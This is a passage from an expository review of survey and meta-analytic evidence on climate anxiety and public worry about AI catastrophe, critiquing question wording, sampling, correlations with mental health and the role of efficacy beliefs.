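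In panels that anyone can join, careless or insincere answers can also make a rare belief look common. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) cites an online poll of this type in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When the Pew Research Center put the same question to a panel it had recruited at random, 3% agreed. Such answers are unlikely to account for most of a figure as high as 59%, however.

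The wording matters more for the 45% figure. It shows that many people thought their feelings about the climate had harmed their daily lives, but not how often or how badly. Someone who had one bad night after a documentary and someone who had dropped out of university in despair could both reasonably have said yes. Respondents also had to judge for themselves whether the cause was climate change or something else, such as exams or the pandemic.

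In some countries, people may also have been thinking of disasters they had lived through, not only what they knew about climate change. Goldberg and colleagues, whose study is in the review by Rodney-Wolf and colleagues, put similar statements to 1,200 teenagers in Bangladesh after the 2023 flood season. In Barisal, which floods often, 98% agreed that their feelings about climate change negatively affected their daily life, compared with 67% in the capital, Dhaka. Hickman and colleagues included the Philippines, India and other places where many people have lived through storms or floods, so their 45% figure doesn't measure only the distress that comes from knowing about climate change.

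A later survey of 15,793 Americans aged 16 to 25 gave similar results. Ogunbode and colleagues report that 43% believed climate change was affecting their mental health, and 38% thought their feelings about it were harming their daily functioning. The sample is large, but these are again people's own judgements about what is affecting them.

Results from the Climate Change Anxiety Scale look very different. Ogunbode and colleagues gave it to 461 students at English universities and to 400 other British residents aged 18 to 25, between November 2021 and March 2022. Only 6.5% of the students and 7.8% of the other group had moderate or severe climate anxiety, and the average score in both groups was 1.40 out of 5. The researchers advertised a study of anxiety and mental health and did not mention the climate until the end, so they did not particularly attract people upset about it. But neither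 sample was representative, and 87% of the students were women.

The table below sets these results beside others that Rodney-Wolf and colleagues collected.

| Young people surveyed | Who was counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1,943 Australians aged 15 to 19 | At least somewhat concerned | 89% |
| The same Australians | Very or extremely concerned | 69% |
| 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries (Hickman and colleagues) | Very or extremely worried | 59% |
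| 2,652 Kenyan secondary-school pupils | At least moderately worried | 47% |
| 772 British children aged 8 to 12 | At least quite worried | 42% |
| 128,484 Norwegian secondary-school pupils | At least quite worried | 38% |
| About 3,000 Swedish pupils aged 16 to 17 | Worried often or almost always | 34% |
| 281 Australians aged 18 to 24 | At least "sometimes" affected, on the Climate Change Anxiety Scale | 24% |
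| 400 British residents aged 18 to 25 (Ogunbode and colleagues) | Moderate or severe on the Climate Change Anxiety Scale | 8% |

The Norwegian figure deserves more weight than most because so many pupils took part. It suggests that well over a third of teenagers in a rich, relatively safe country are quite or very worried. The lowest figures are better guides to impairment, but they depend on where the researchers set the cutoff. The scale can also give high scores. In Turkey, Ediz and Yanik used it with 306 young people, a third of them climate activists, and found an average of 3.69, far above the British 1.40. Even the non-activists averaged 3.34. A gap that large may reflect recruitment and translation as much as how people in the two countries feel.

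Two other British figures are easy to misread. In a survey of more than 2,000 people aged 8 to 16, one in five said they had had bad dreams about climate change, but a child who has had one such dream is not necessarily distressed. In 2020 the Royal College of Psychiatrists reported that 57% of child and adolescent psychiatrists in England were seeing patients distressed by the climate crisis. That figure counts psychiatrists with at least one such patient, so it doesn't show how many children are distressed.

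### Climate change beside other worries

People who tell pollsters they are very worried about climate change may be more worried about money. In a 2025 poll cited by Ogunbode and colleagues, 2,307 people in Britain aged 16 to 29 considered 13 issues that might make them feel nervous, anxious or on edge. Money came first, followed by pressure at work and job security or unemployment. Climate change and the environment came last. In a 2021 survey, Britons of the same generation named climate change as an important concern, but most often cited money, wellbeing and career prospects as their main sources of stress.

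Vercammen and colleagues had measured how often 539 British young adults worried about various subjects. Their index compares climate change with the rest:

relative climate worry = frequency of worrying about climate change ÷ median frequency of worrying about seven other issues

The seven issues were finances, career, COVID-19, studies, relationships, politics and the economy, and people rated each from 1 ("never") to 5 ("very often"). The score is a person's rating for climate change divided by their median rating for the other issues, so a student who gave climate change a 4 and had a median of 3 for the others would score 1.33. A score above 1 means that climate change worries the person more than a typical other issue. Using the published data, Ogunbode and colleagues estimated that 13.8% of participants scored above 1.

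Some researchers explain such rankings by a "finite pool of worry", in which worry about one threat leaves less for others. The evidence is mixed on whether worry about climate change fell during the pandemic and armed conflicts. In Vercammen's data, people who worried more often about climate change also worried more often about politics, the economy and their relationships. This suggests that some people are more prone to worry than others, whatever the subject. It doesn't refute the idea of a finite pool, since a new crisis could still make a person worry less about climate change for a while.

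Surveys also differ in what they ask people to rank. When pollsters asked British adults in 2024 to name the most important issues facing the country, 57% mentioned climate change, compared with 85% for the health service and 84% for the cost of living. Naming climate change as a major national problem is a form of concern, while the young people who ranked it last were saying what made them anxious, so both results could be accurate. A problem that comes last on average could also be the main source of distress for a few people, as Ogunbode and colleagues acknowledge.

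### What "AI anxiety" scales measure

Scales of "AI anxiety" are mostly about jobs, learning and everyday use. *Artificial intelligence anxiety* (Jo, 2026), a review of the subject, identifies the Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale as a representative tool. Its four parts cover the difficulty of learning to use AI, the fear of losing one's job to it, unease about humanlike machines, and "sociotechnical blindness", which includes people's dependence on AI systems and the possibility that these systems will exclude humans. No part is specifically about human extinction. An eight-part model by Li and Huang does include anxiety about existential risk, alongside privacy, bias, job loss and other matters.

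In *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, Uğur and Dursun combined existing scales into a 63-item questionnaire and gave it to 1,151 adults in 2024. Three items were about "cybernetic revolt", the fear that AI will act on its own or dominate people. Eighteen measured confidence with technology or interest in learning about AI, which are not forms of anxiety. Uğur and Dursun also define sociotechnical blindness differently from Jo, as the sense that society is overlooking AI's risks.

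A translator who expects software to take her job could therefore score high on these scales without ever having thought about extinction, while someone who lies awake thinking about extinction but uses chatbots happily might score much lower. A high average score shows that people are uneasy about AI but gives little idea of how many fear a catastrophe. None of these scales measures whether thoughts about AI catastrophe disturb a person's sleep, work and friendships, as the Climate Change Anxiety Scale does for climate change.

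### Polls about AI

The American Psychiatric Association's *Annual Mental Health Poll Finds Americans Anxious About Current Events* (2026) reports that 53% of 2,201 adults polled in April 2026 said they were somewhat or very anxious about the impact of emerging technology, including AI, up from 44% a year earlier. The question covers a wide range of concerns, from job losses to children confiding in chatbots, and 58% of those polled were concerned about children doing so. More people were anxious about bills and current events (62% each) and the economy (71%) than about technology.

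Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Another 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. Roser, who quotes this result, gives the exact wording as "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" The poll followed well-publicised warnings about AI agents going out of control, but when asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

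Quinnipiac called random telephone numbers for its earlier AI poll in March 2026, which avoids the problems of panels that anyone can join. But the answers are hard to interpret. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has pointed out that people may answer such a question by saying how likely they think extinction is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel about it. Almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad, so a person who thinks it very unlikely and never worries about it might still call herself "somewhat concerned". The words "could potentially threaten" also make it easy to agree.

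YouGov used stronger wording in another 2026 poll, asking Americans how concerned they were that a technology would cause the end of the human race. Only 41% were very or somewhat concerned, including 14% who were very concerned. Concern about technology in general should be at least as common as concern about AI alone, since AI is a technology. The two polls also differed in date and method, but the comparison shows how much answers can shift when "could potentially threaten" becomes "will cause" and AI isn't mentioned.

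Trends are easier to trust when a pollster repeats a question. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026. Among conservatives, it barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Nothing about the technology explains the difference, so politics probably affects what people say about AI, as it has long affected what they say about the climate.

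The answer options also affect the results. Roser compared five surveys that recruited people at random, and all five found more Americans negative than positive about AI. In Pew's, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned, but 37% chose a middle option. The Yeshiva World's *AI ANXIETY* (2026) reports that a September 2026 CNN poll found three-quarters of Americans felt more "fearful and concerned" than "hopeful and excited" about AI's rapid growth. Because the first option combines fear and concern, the poll can't show how many people are frightened and how many merely disapprove.

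### Whether worry about AI enters daily life

Rethink Priorities tried to avoid this ambiguity in April 2023 by asking 2,444 American adults how much they worried, in their daily lives, about the negative effects of AI on themselves and society. It estimated that 72% worried only a little or not at all, 21% a fair amount, and fewer than 10% a lot or more. A YouGov poll from around the same time found that 46% were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. Among the people who worried in the Rethink Priorities survey, expecting AI to do more harm than good was more common than expecting it to cause extinction, which suggests that they had more ordinary harms in mind.

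Public attention to AI has grown enormously since then, so the share who worry every day is probably higher now. Such results date quickly. *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a small survey from the same period, in which most of 402 Americans disagreed with the statement "I worry that AI will take over the world". The article appeared in March 2026, but the researchers had collected their data in June 2023.

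More recent evidence suggests that people can still believe in the danger without giving it much thought. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June 2026. In the poll, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% placed AI among their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of all respondents, did not rank AI as a top issue.

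It may be too strong to say that voters don't care. They could think that extinction is likely but far off, that politicians can do nothing about it, or that a pollster's question about "issues" refers to prices and healthcare. Some may be avoiding the subject, as the extended parallel process model predicts, and would be hard to distinguish in a poll from people who aren't bothered. These polls show that concern about AI catastrophe is widespread in the United States. Pollsters didn't ask whether this concern keeps people from sleeping or working, so the polls can't be used to estimate how many people it impairs.

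### A survey with rates near 90%

In a Saudi survey by Alkhalifah and colleagues (*Frontiers in Psychiatry*, 2024), between 79% and 96% of participants reported each of Tillich's anxieties. These figures cannot be the rates in any population, including Saudi Arabia's.

The 300 participants filled in an English-language form distributed through social media. Half were in their twenties, and just over half worked or studied in health, science or engineering. People who dislike a topic or feel strongly about it are more likely to open and finish such a form. The researchers excluded anyone with a past mental-health diagnosis, which should have lowered the rates but doesn't make the sample typical of the country.

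The wording of the questions is a bigger problem. The researchers put a phrase about recent developments in AI in front of every statement in a general questionnaire about existential anxiety. With that phrase added, 90% said yes to "I often think about death, and this causes me anxiety". Yet 48% of participants also said they were unaware of recent developments in AI such as ChatGPT. Many people probably ignored the added phrase and answered the original question, so the figures mix anxiety about AI with anxiety they already had.

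The scoring then raised the figures further. Most of the six concerns had two statements, one expressing the anxiety and one denying it. For emptiness, 157 people agreed that things once important in life now seemed empty, and 171 rejected the statement "I never think about emptiness". The researchers reported that 237 people, or 79%, had the concern, which is the result one gets by counting anyone who gave *either* answer. If so, the number who gave both is

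157 + 171 − 237 = 91

or 30% of the sample. Rejecting "I never think about emptiness" is also a very weak sign of distress, since it requires only that a person sometimes thinks about it.

When asked whether they agreed that "I know life has meaning", 82% of participants said no, which is hardly believable of any large group, let alone one in a deeply religious country. Either many misunderstood the sentence with its added phrase, or the researchers mislabelled the answers. The article is also inconsistent about basic facts, giving 64% of participants as employed in the text and 32% in a table. The survey shows little more than that some people in Saudi Arabia will endorse bleak statements in a questionnaire about AI.

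### Teenagers and nuclear war in the 1980s

Researchers had the same problems in the 1980s when they tried to find out how many teenagers feared nuclear war. John Goldenring and Ronald Doctor gave adolescents in California a list of possible worries, including bad grades, the death of a parent and nuclear war, without revealing at the start that nuclear war was their subject. Nuclear war still came near the top of the list, though behind the death of a parent. Gregory Diamond and Jerald Bachman used annual surveys of American high-school seniors that covered many subjects. The share who said they often worried about nuclear war rose severalfold between the mid-1970s and the early 1980s, as relations between the United States and the Soviet Union worsened.

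Both approaches still prompt the teenager to think about nuclear war. When American researchers asked young people to name their own worries, fewer mentioned it. A list reminds people of dangers that they take seriously but rarely think about. Someone who picks nuclear war from a list may be sincerely worried while reading it and soon forget about it. An open question is a better guide to what is already on people's minds, though it misses worries that they find hard to put into words or embarrassing to admit.

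Questions that make people choose a single risk can also mislead, because they hide concern about the others. In the 2023 survey by Rethink Priorities, 42% of American adults picked nuclear war as the most likely cause of human extinction and only 4% picked AI. Someone who thought AI was almost as likely as nuclear war would not be counted in the 4%.

War has also produced some of the highest worry scores in recent British research. In March 2022, weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Ogunbode and colleagues found that their 400 young British residents averaged 4.09 out of 5 for worry about the invasion and 1.40 out of 5 for climate anxiety. The two scores can't be compared directly, because the first came from a single question about worry and the second from 13 items about nightmares, lost concentration and unfinished work.

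## Whether people who worry more have worse mental health

People with more climate anxiety tend to have worse mental health, but the link is modest and almost all the evidence is cross-sectional. Researchers usually correlate people's scores on a climate questionnaire with their scores on one about mood, anxiety or stress. A correlation ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means the scores show no tendency to rise or fall together.

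Several meta-analyses have combined such studies, averaging their results and giving more weight to the more precise ones. *A meta-analysis on the relationship between climate anxiety and wellbeing* (Gago, Sargisson and Milfont, 2024) included only studies that used the Climate Change Anxiety Scale, so that the results would be comparable. *A systematic review and meta‐analysis on the relationship of eco‐emotions* (Rana, Morris and colleagues, 2026) covered young adults aged 18 to 29, most of them university students. *Systematic Review of the Links between Eco-Distress and Mental Health* (Gebhardt, Westermann and colleagues, 2025) covered adults of all ages and 15 different questionnaires.

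| Review | What the researchers compared | Studies | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gago and colleagues | Climate anxiety and wellbeing | 25 | −0.296 |
| Rana and colleagues | Eco-anxiety and general anxiety | 33 | 0.34 |
| Rana and colleagues | Eco-anxiety and depression | 21 | 0.29 |
| Rana and colleagues | Eco-anxiety and stress | 10 | 0.30 |
| Gebhardt and colleagues | Eco-distress and poor mental health | 51 | 0.32 |

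The first figure is negative only because a high wellbeing score means good mental health. The reviews agree closely, but they share many of their studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Clara Kühner's analysis, the largest, covered 94 studies and 170,747 adults in 27 countries. It also found that people with more climate anxiety had lower wellbeing. Peuskens, Detraux and colleagues (2026), in *Association between climate change awareness-related psychological distress and mental health*, reviewed 67 studies without averaging their results. They accepted only questionnaires that measured some interference with daily life, but most of the correlations with depression, anxiety or stress were still weak to moderate.

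Averages like these can be too high if researchers leave weak results unpublished. Rana and colleagues found signs of this for depression. When they added eight hypothetical studies to stand in for those that seemed to be missing, the correlation fell from 0.29 to 0.18. This method is unreliable when studies differ as much as these do, so 0.18 is better treated as a cautious estimate than as the corrected value. Gago and colleagues included theses and other unpublished work, and found about the same link in it as in journal articles.

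### What a correlation of −0.296 means

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one score that goes along with variation in the other:

(−0.296)² ≈ 0.09

In a linear model, climate anxiety and wellbeing therefore share about 9% of their variation.

It may be easier to picture people divided into halves. Suppose 1,000 people fill in both questionnaires, and both sets of scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If the two scores were unrelated, half of the 500 more anxious people would fall in the less well half of the group. With a correlation of −0.296, the share is

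1/2 + arcsin(0.296)/π ≈ 0.60

or about 300 of the 500. The other 200 have more climate anxiety than most people and also better wellbeing than most. Real scores on the Climate Change Anxiety Scale bunch up near the bottom, so the 60% is only an approximation.

A difference of this size could matter across a whole population, but it is a poor guide to any one person's mental health. Four in ten of the more anxious people would still be in the half with better mental health. Gebhardt and colleagues advise clinicians to treat answers to eco-distress questionnaires as a starting point for an interview, and not to use the questionnaires to screen patients.

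### Why the studies disagree

The correlation also varies widely between studies. In those that Gago and colleagues collected, it ran from −0.663 to 0.088, and they estimated that a new study's result would probably fall between −0.539 and 0.109. Over that predicted range, the share of the more anxious half of people who are also in the less well half would run from 68% to 47%.

Gebhardt and colleagues could explain little of this spread. The average age of the participants, the proportion of women, the region and the choice of eco-distress questionnaire each accounted for little of it. Only the kind of mental-health questionnaire helped, explaining about 20% of the variation between studies. They write that 92% remained unexplained, but their own 20% implies about 80%. The 92% is the share of the remaining spread that reflects real differences between studies rather than chance.

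According to *Study*, a Leipzig University press release (Sika, 2025), Kühner's team found that some correlations depended on how researchers had measured climate anxiety. That may not contradict Gebhardt's result, because Kühner's team examined links with 33 characteristics, only some of which concern mental health.

Most studies have not measured exactly what people worry about, which might explain more of the variation in their results. Gago and colleagues describe earlier research that separates "micro-worry", about oneself and one's family, from "macro-worry", about distant people, nature or the future of the world. Poorer mental health seems to be associated mainly with micro-worry. They also describe a 2005 study by Maria Ojala, who found two groups of teenagers with high environmental worry, one with low wellbeing and one with high. The group with high wellbeing felt more hope, more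 anger and, above all, a stronger sense of meaning. If samples contain these kinds of worriers in different proportions, their correlations between worry and mental health will differ even when the studies use the same questionnaires.

### Questions that overlap

Part of the correlation between climate worry and poor mental health may arise because the two questionnaires ask nearly the same thing. Suppose someone sleeps badly because of a noisy street and thinks about climate change while lying awake. He may report on the climate questionnaire that thinking about climate change makes it hard to sleep, and on the mental health questionnaire that he has trouble sleeping. These answers would raise the correlation even though climate change didn't affect his sleep.

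Overlapping questions may inflate the link between climate anxiety and poor mental health. The Climate Change Anxiety Scale includes an item about climate concerns making it hard to have fun with family or friends, and a common depression questionnaire has one about not getting any enjoyment out of things. Gago and colleagues found weaker correlations with positive measures, such as satisfaction with life, than with symptoms, as one would expect if the overlap inflates the link. But this difference could also arise because climate anxiety adds unpleasant feelings to people's lives without taking away the pleasant ones.

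Gebhardt and colleagues tested for overlap more directly. They checked whether each item on each eco-distress questionnaire named a symptom of generalised anxiety disorder or depression, ignoring any mention of the climate. The share of items that did ranged from none to all, depending on the questionnaire. Yet questionnaires with more overlap did not have reliably higher correlations with anxiety or depression. This is fairly good evidence that overlap is not the main source of the link, though the questionnaires differ in many other ways that could have masked an effect.

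Another check is to measure climate anxiety without asking about sleep, work or concentration. For *Climate anxiety, wellbeing and pro-environmental action*, Ogunbode, Doran and colleagues (2022) asked 12,246 people in 32 countries how calm, tense, relaxed, anxious, peaceful, worried or terrified they felt about climate change at that moment. Some earlier studies of plain worry had found no meaningful link with mental health, but here people with more climate anxiety had lower wellbeing in every country except Japan. Each extra point of anxiety, on a scale from 1 to 5, was associated with 0.24 points less wellbeing on a scale from 0 to 5. Given the spread of scores, that is equivalent to a correlation of roughly −0.2.

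The link therefore seems to remain, though somewhat weaker, without the questions about impairment. Even these two questionnaires overlap a little. On the wellbeing questionnaire, people rate how often they have felt "calm and relaxed" in the past two weeks, and both words also appear in the climate anxiety questionnaire.

### Anxious people and worrying news

A bigger problem is neuroticism, the lasting tendency to feel anxious, sad or irritable, which could produce both climate anxiety and low wellbeing.

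It is possible to work out roughly how much this might matter. If general anxiety were the only connection between climate anxiety and wellbeing, their correlation would be the product of the two correlations that link each of them to general anxiety. Rana and colleagues put the correlation between eco-anxiety and general anxiety at 0.34. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that the correlation between general anxiety and wellbeing is −0.6. Then general anxiety alone would produce a correlation of

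0.34 × (−0.6) ≈ −0.20

which is about two-thirds of the −0.296 that Gago and colleagues found. The −0.6 is an assumption and the 0.34 comes from young adults only, so this isn't an estimate of the true share. It does show that general anxiety could account for much of the link even though it is only moderately related to climate anxiety.

Ogunbode and colleagues doubt that an anxious disposition explains much of the correlation, because so many of their participants had negative feelings about climate change. That argument is weak, because the correlation depends on differences in how anxious people are, and temperament could cause those differences even if everyone worried. Peuskens and colleagues cite better evidence from a study in which a general tendency to feel anxious was only a minor predictor of impairment from climate anxiety.

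Kühner's team addressed the problem by testing whether climate anxiety is related to other characteristics after accounting for general anxiety. Dunne reports that it is, with examples including being young, being female and acting to reduce emissions. This is a good reason to think that climate anxiety is more than general anxiety. If the two were the same, climate anxiety should not predict who cuts their emissions any better than general anxiety does.

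Kühner told Dunne that climate anxiety and general anxiety are therefore distinct constructs. They can still be related, as height and weight are. The finding also does not show that climate anxiety harms anyone. For that, one would first want to know whether, among people who are equally anxious in general, those with more climate anxiety have lower wellbeing. The examples of age, gender and climate action do not answer this. Even if people with more climate anxiety did have lower wellbeing, the cause could be something else, such as loneliness or money trouble.

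Poor mental health may also lead people to worry more. Gago and colleagues point out that people with symptoms of depression or anxiety may pay more attention to threatening news about the climate, or interpret it more negatively.

Researchers may not always be able to separate worry about the climate from personal worries. Ogunbode and colleagues give the example of someone in poor housing who fears a flood and knows that climate change has made one more likely. Adjusting for "personal" worries would also remove part of this person's climate anxiety.

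### People with psychiatric diagnoses

Reverse causation is easiest to see in people who are already ill, but only three of the 67 studies in the review by Peuskens and colleagues took place in psychiatric populations. In one of them, Jones and colleagues found that 28% of patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder had obsessions and compulsions directly related to climate change. Some repeatedly checked their pets' water bowls because they feared that rising temperatures would dry them up and the animals would die of thirst. It seems more likely that an existing disorder took on a new subject than that climate news caused it, although the news may have made it worse.

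Another of the three studies suggested that patients with depression focus more on the sadness that climate change evokes, while patients with anxiety disorders or post-traumatic stress focus more on the threat. Since Peuskens and colleagues finished their search in February 2025, Gebhardt, Beckord and colleagues (2025) have linked out-patients' eco-distress to the strategies they use to regulate their emotions (*Higher levels of eco-distress in psychotherapy out-patients with depressive and anxious symptoms*).

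Poor mental health seems to make distress about climate change more likely. In the general population, Vercammen and colleagues found that people with a current psychiatric diagnosis or treatment had about 1.9 times the odds of moderate distress and 3.1 times the odds of high distress. But Peuskens and colleagues found that only a minority of people at risk of mental illness were moderately or severely distressed about the climate.

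### Exposure to news about climate change

If knowledge of climate change causes anxiety, people who hear more about its effects should be more anxious. Ogunbode and colleagues tested this in their 32 countries by asking people how often they read or heard about the impacts of climate change, on a nine-point scale from "never" to "more than 10 times per day". People who heard about them more often were slightly more anxious. Each step up the scale went with an increase of 0.03 to 0.04 points in climate anxiety, which was scored from 1 to 5. Someone who heard about the impacts most often would score about 0.3 points higher than someone who never did.

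Hearing about solutions was not associated with more or less anxiety. Ogunbode and colleagues had expected it to go with less, because an earlier experiment had found that optimistic news about carbon emissions reduced distress. Anxiety was more strongly associated with how much attention people gave to climate information than with how often they came across it. It differed by about 0.36 points between people who gave the information no attention and those who gave it a lot.

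The strongest link was with the feelings of friends and family. People who said these were worried or distressed about climate change were more anxious themselves, by 0.23 points for each point on that questionnaire. Perhaps seeing people close to us worry convinces us that worry is justified. Anxious people may also seek out anxious friends, or assume that others feel as they do.

The same doubt applies to the news, because a frightened person may look for more information, notice it more readily or remember more of it. Ogunbode and colleagues think that anxiety and attention probably increase each other. The results are compatible with the awareness pathway, but all of these factors, together with age and gender, accounted for only 13% of the variation in climate anxiety.

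People who had been through floods in the past five years were no more anxious about climate change than people who had not. This makes it less likely that the anxiety in this study came mainly from memories of disaster. But flooding was the only kind of disaster in the analysis, and Kühner's team found across many studies that people who had experienced the effects of climate change were more anxious about it.

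### Beyond rich countries and climate change

Of the 94 studies in Kühner's analysis, 56 came from Europe, 12 from North America, 7 from Australia and New Zealand, 7 from Asia, and one each from Africa and South America. The other 10 spanned several continents. *A Systematic Review of Climate Emotions and Mental Health in Adults* (Pitt, Norris and Pecl, 2023) found a similar imbalance, with participants coming mainly from high-income countries in 32 of its 36 studies. The reviewers rated 19 of the 36 as lower in quality.

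Some of this is due to how researchers search for studies. Kim-Pong Tam, an environmental psychologist in Hong Kong, told Dunne that teams usually include only studies in languages they can read, so they miss work in local journals. Charles Ogunbode, who led the 32-country study, sees a deeper problem with the concept of climate anxiety. He told Dunne that anger and grief about climate change are more prominent than anxiety in Turkey, and that young people in three African countries mostly expressed a kind of helpless pessimism. A researcher who measured only anxiety in these places might conclude that people were coping well.

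The 32-country study is the best available evidence on whether the link with wellbeing holds in poorer countries. It found the link in Nigeria, Tanzania, Uganda, Pakistan and the Philippines. The link was no stronger or weaker in countries that were richer, more individualistic or more exposed to extreme weather. However, the participants were mostly university students, with an average age of 23, and students in Uganda or Tanzania are probably much better off than most people there. People's answers to the anxiety questionnaire's seven items were also less consistent with each other in Oman, Egypt and Nigeria than in Finland or Brazil, which would make any link harder to detect.

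None of these reviews covers fear of AI catastrophe, so the correlation of about 0.3 may not apply to it. The AI anxiety scales discussed earlier would not provide a comparable figure, because they mostly measure other concerns. Researchers would need a questionnaire specifically about AI catastrophe, and separate measures of general anxiety and mental health. They would probably find some correlation even if news about AI harmed nobody, because people who are anxious about most things are probably anxious about AI too.

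## Whether people who feel able to act are less distressed

Some surveys have found that people who believe they can do something about climate change are less distressed about it than people who don't, and others have found the opposite. Rodney-Wolf and colleagues reviewed research on people under 25 and counted three studies in which hope or a sense of agency went with more anxiety and worry about the climate, and two in which pessimism or low self-efficacy did. Much of the disagreement comes from treating general confidence, belief that one can help with climate change, and climate action as the same thing.

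### General confidence

General self-efficacy is confidence in one's ability to deal with whatever comes up. *Psychometric properties of the German Hogg Eco-Anxiety scale* (Henschel, Franke and Jagla-Franke, 2025) measured it with three questions in 322 German-speaking adults, recruited mainly through university mailing lists and social media. More confident people had slightly lower scores on the Hogg scale, with a correlation of −0.19.

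The link almost disappeared when Henschel and colleagues took general psychological distress into account. Their figures imply a correlation of about −0.33 between self-efficacy and general distress, which in turn had a correlation of 0.53 with eco-anxiety. If general distress were the only connection between self-efficacy and eco-anxiety, their correlation would be

0.53 × (−0.33) ≈ −0.17

which is close to the −0.19 that the researchers found. They conclude that their results do not support raising self-efficacy as a way to relieve eco-anxiety. That goes too far. Confidence might reduce general distress, which might then reduce eco-anxiety, and adjusting for distress would hide this benefit. It is just as possible that distress destroys people's confidence.

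Anxiety about one's personal impact on the planet was the only part of the Hogg scale with no clear link to self-efficacy. It is also the part closest to guilt. General confidence may therefore do little to relieve the guilt that, according to the responsibility account, troubles people like Denise.

Innocenti and colleagues found a similar pattern in their 394 Italian adults. The correlation between general self-efficacy and the cognitive part of the Climate Change Anxiety Scale was −0.25. Their own figures suggest that the loss of confidence they blame for eco-paralysis has only a small effect on what people do. They estimated two routes from anxiety to environmental behaviour, which they scored from 19 to 95. On the direct route, each extra point of climate anxiety went with 1.49 more points of behaviour. On the other route, each extra point of anxiety went with 0.324 fewer points of self-efficacy,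 and each point of self-efficacy went with 0.53 points of behaviour:

−0.324 × 0.53 ≈ −0.17

The lost confidence would offset only about a ninth of the extra behaviour. Innocenti and colleagues had no questionnaire for eco-paralysis, and inferred it from this effect of lost confidence on behaviour.

### Belief that one can help with climate change

Researchers who ask about climate change specifically tend to find the reverse. In *Media Exposure to Climate Change, Anxiety, and Efficacy Beliefs*, Acquadro Maran and Begotti (2021) gave questionnaires in class to 312 humanities students at the University of Turin. Nearly all the students they asked (98%) took part, so the sample does not over-represent those with strong feelings about the subject. Students who believed more strongly that they could help solve the climate crisis felt more anxious, tense or terrified about it. The correlation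 was 0.30 for belief in one's own contribution and 0.21 for belief in what young people could do together.

The second figure adds little to the first, because most students who believed in their generation also believed in themselves. The correlation between the two beliefs was 0.675. The correlation between collective efficacy and anxiety among students with equal individual efficacy is

(0.211 − 0.304 × 0.675) / √((1 − 0.304²)(1 − 0.675²)) ≈ 0.01

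so collective efficacy on its own had practically no link with anxiety. This is disappointing for anyone who hopes that faith in a group is a special source of comfort, though one sample of students cannot settle the matter.

One statement about individual efficacy was "I trust that I can do my part to solve the climate crisis". A student can agree with this and still expect the crisis to get worse, so it measures readiness to contribute more than a sense of control over the outcome.

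In a much larger study in Quebec, *Adolescents' impairment due to climate anxiety is associated with self-efficacy* (Turcotte-Tremblay, Fortier and colleagues, 2024), 45,362 secondary-school pupils reported how often thinking about climate change made it hard to sleep and how often they believed they could do something to help address the problem. After adjustment for age, gender and type of school, 49% of those who often had trouble sleeping also often believed they could help, compared with 9.4% of those who never had trouble sleeping.

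The belief question asked how often pupils believed they could help, whereas researchers usually ask how certain people are that they can do something. Turcotte-Tremblay and colleagues acknowledge that the scale was unusual. A pupil who never thinks about climate change could truthfully answer "never" to both questions, and 45% of the pupils said they never believed they could help. Some of the gap between 9.4% and 49% probably reflects how often pupils think about climate change.

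Roughly nine in ten pupils who often believed they could help did not often lose sleep over climate change. Only 1,315 pupils, or 3% of the total, often lost sleep over it. If 49% of them often believed they could help, they made up about 640 of the 6,629 pupils who often held this belief.

### Why the results point in opposite directions

| Study | Belief | Distress | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henschel and colleagues | General self-efficacy | Hogg scale | Less distress (−0.19) |
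| Innocenti and colleagues | General self-efficacy | Cognitive part of the Climate Change Anxiety Scale | Less distress (−0.25) |
| Acquadro Maran and Begotti | Own contribution to solving the climate crisis | Present feelings about climate change | More distress (0.30) |
| Acquadro Maran and Begotti | Young people's joint contribution | Present feelings about climate change | More distress (0.21) |
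| Turcotte-Tremblay and colleagues | How often pupils believe they can help | Sleep lost over climate change | More distress (49% against 9.4%) |

Innocenti's team and the Quebec researchers got opposite results even though both took their distress questions from the Climate Change Anxiety Scale. The split is therefore more likely to come from the kind of belief than from the choice of distress measure.

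People who are anxious or depressed often doubt that they can cope with anything, and they are also more likely to report anxiety about the climate. General distress therefore pushes the correlation between general self-efficacy and climate anxiety below zero. Belief that one can help with climate change depends much more than general self-efficacy does on whether a person cares about the subject. People who never think about it are unlikely to feel either terrified or able to help, while those who read about it every day may feel both, so interest in the subject pushes the correlation between this belief and climate anxiety above zero.

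The Turin figures give some support for this. Students who paid more attention to information about climate change were both more anxious and more convinced that they could help. Among students who paid equal attention, the correlation between anxiety and individual efficacy falls from 0.30 to about 0.22, and the correlation between anxiety and collective efficacy falls from 0.21 to about 0.12. Acquadro Maran and Begotti measured attention with a single question, so a better measure might have reduced the correlations further.

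Denise and Martin differ only in whether they think they can affect what happens. Most surveys compare people like Denise with people who are barely interested in climate change, so they provide little evidence about whether Martin would feel better if he shared her belief.

### Tests of motivated control

According to the idea of motivated control, fear leads people to believe they can help. In *Coping With Climate Anxiety*, Hanss, Doran and colleagues planned a study based on this idea and predicted that climate anxiety and efficacy beliefs would rise together. Hanss, Ogunbode and colleagues later reported two cross-sectional studies in *Evidence for motivated control?*. In the first, which used data from many countries, people with more negative emotions about climate change had stronger beliefs in individual and collective efficacy and took more climate action. The second found a similar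 pattern for worry among citizens in Germany.

These results fit motivated control, but they also fit the two other explanations: that committed environmentalists tend to be hopeful about their own efforts as well as worried, and that people who think they can help feel they ought to be doing more.

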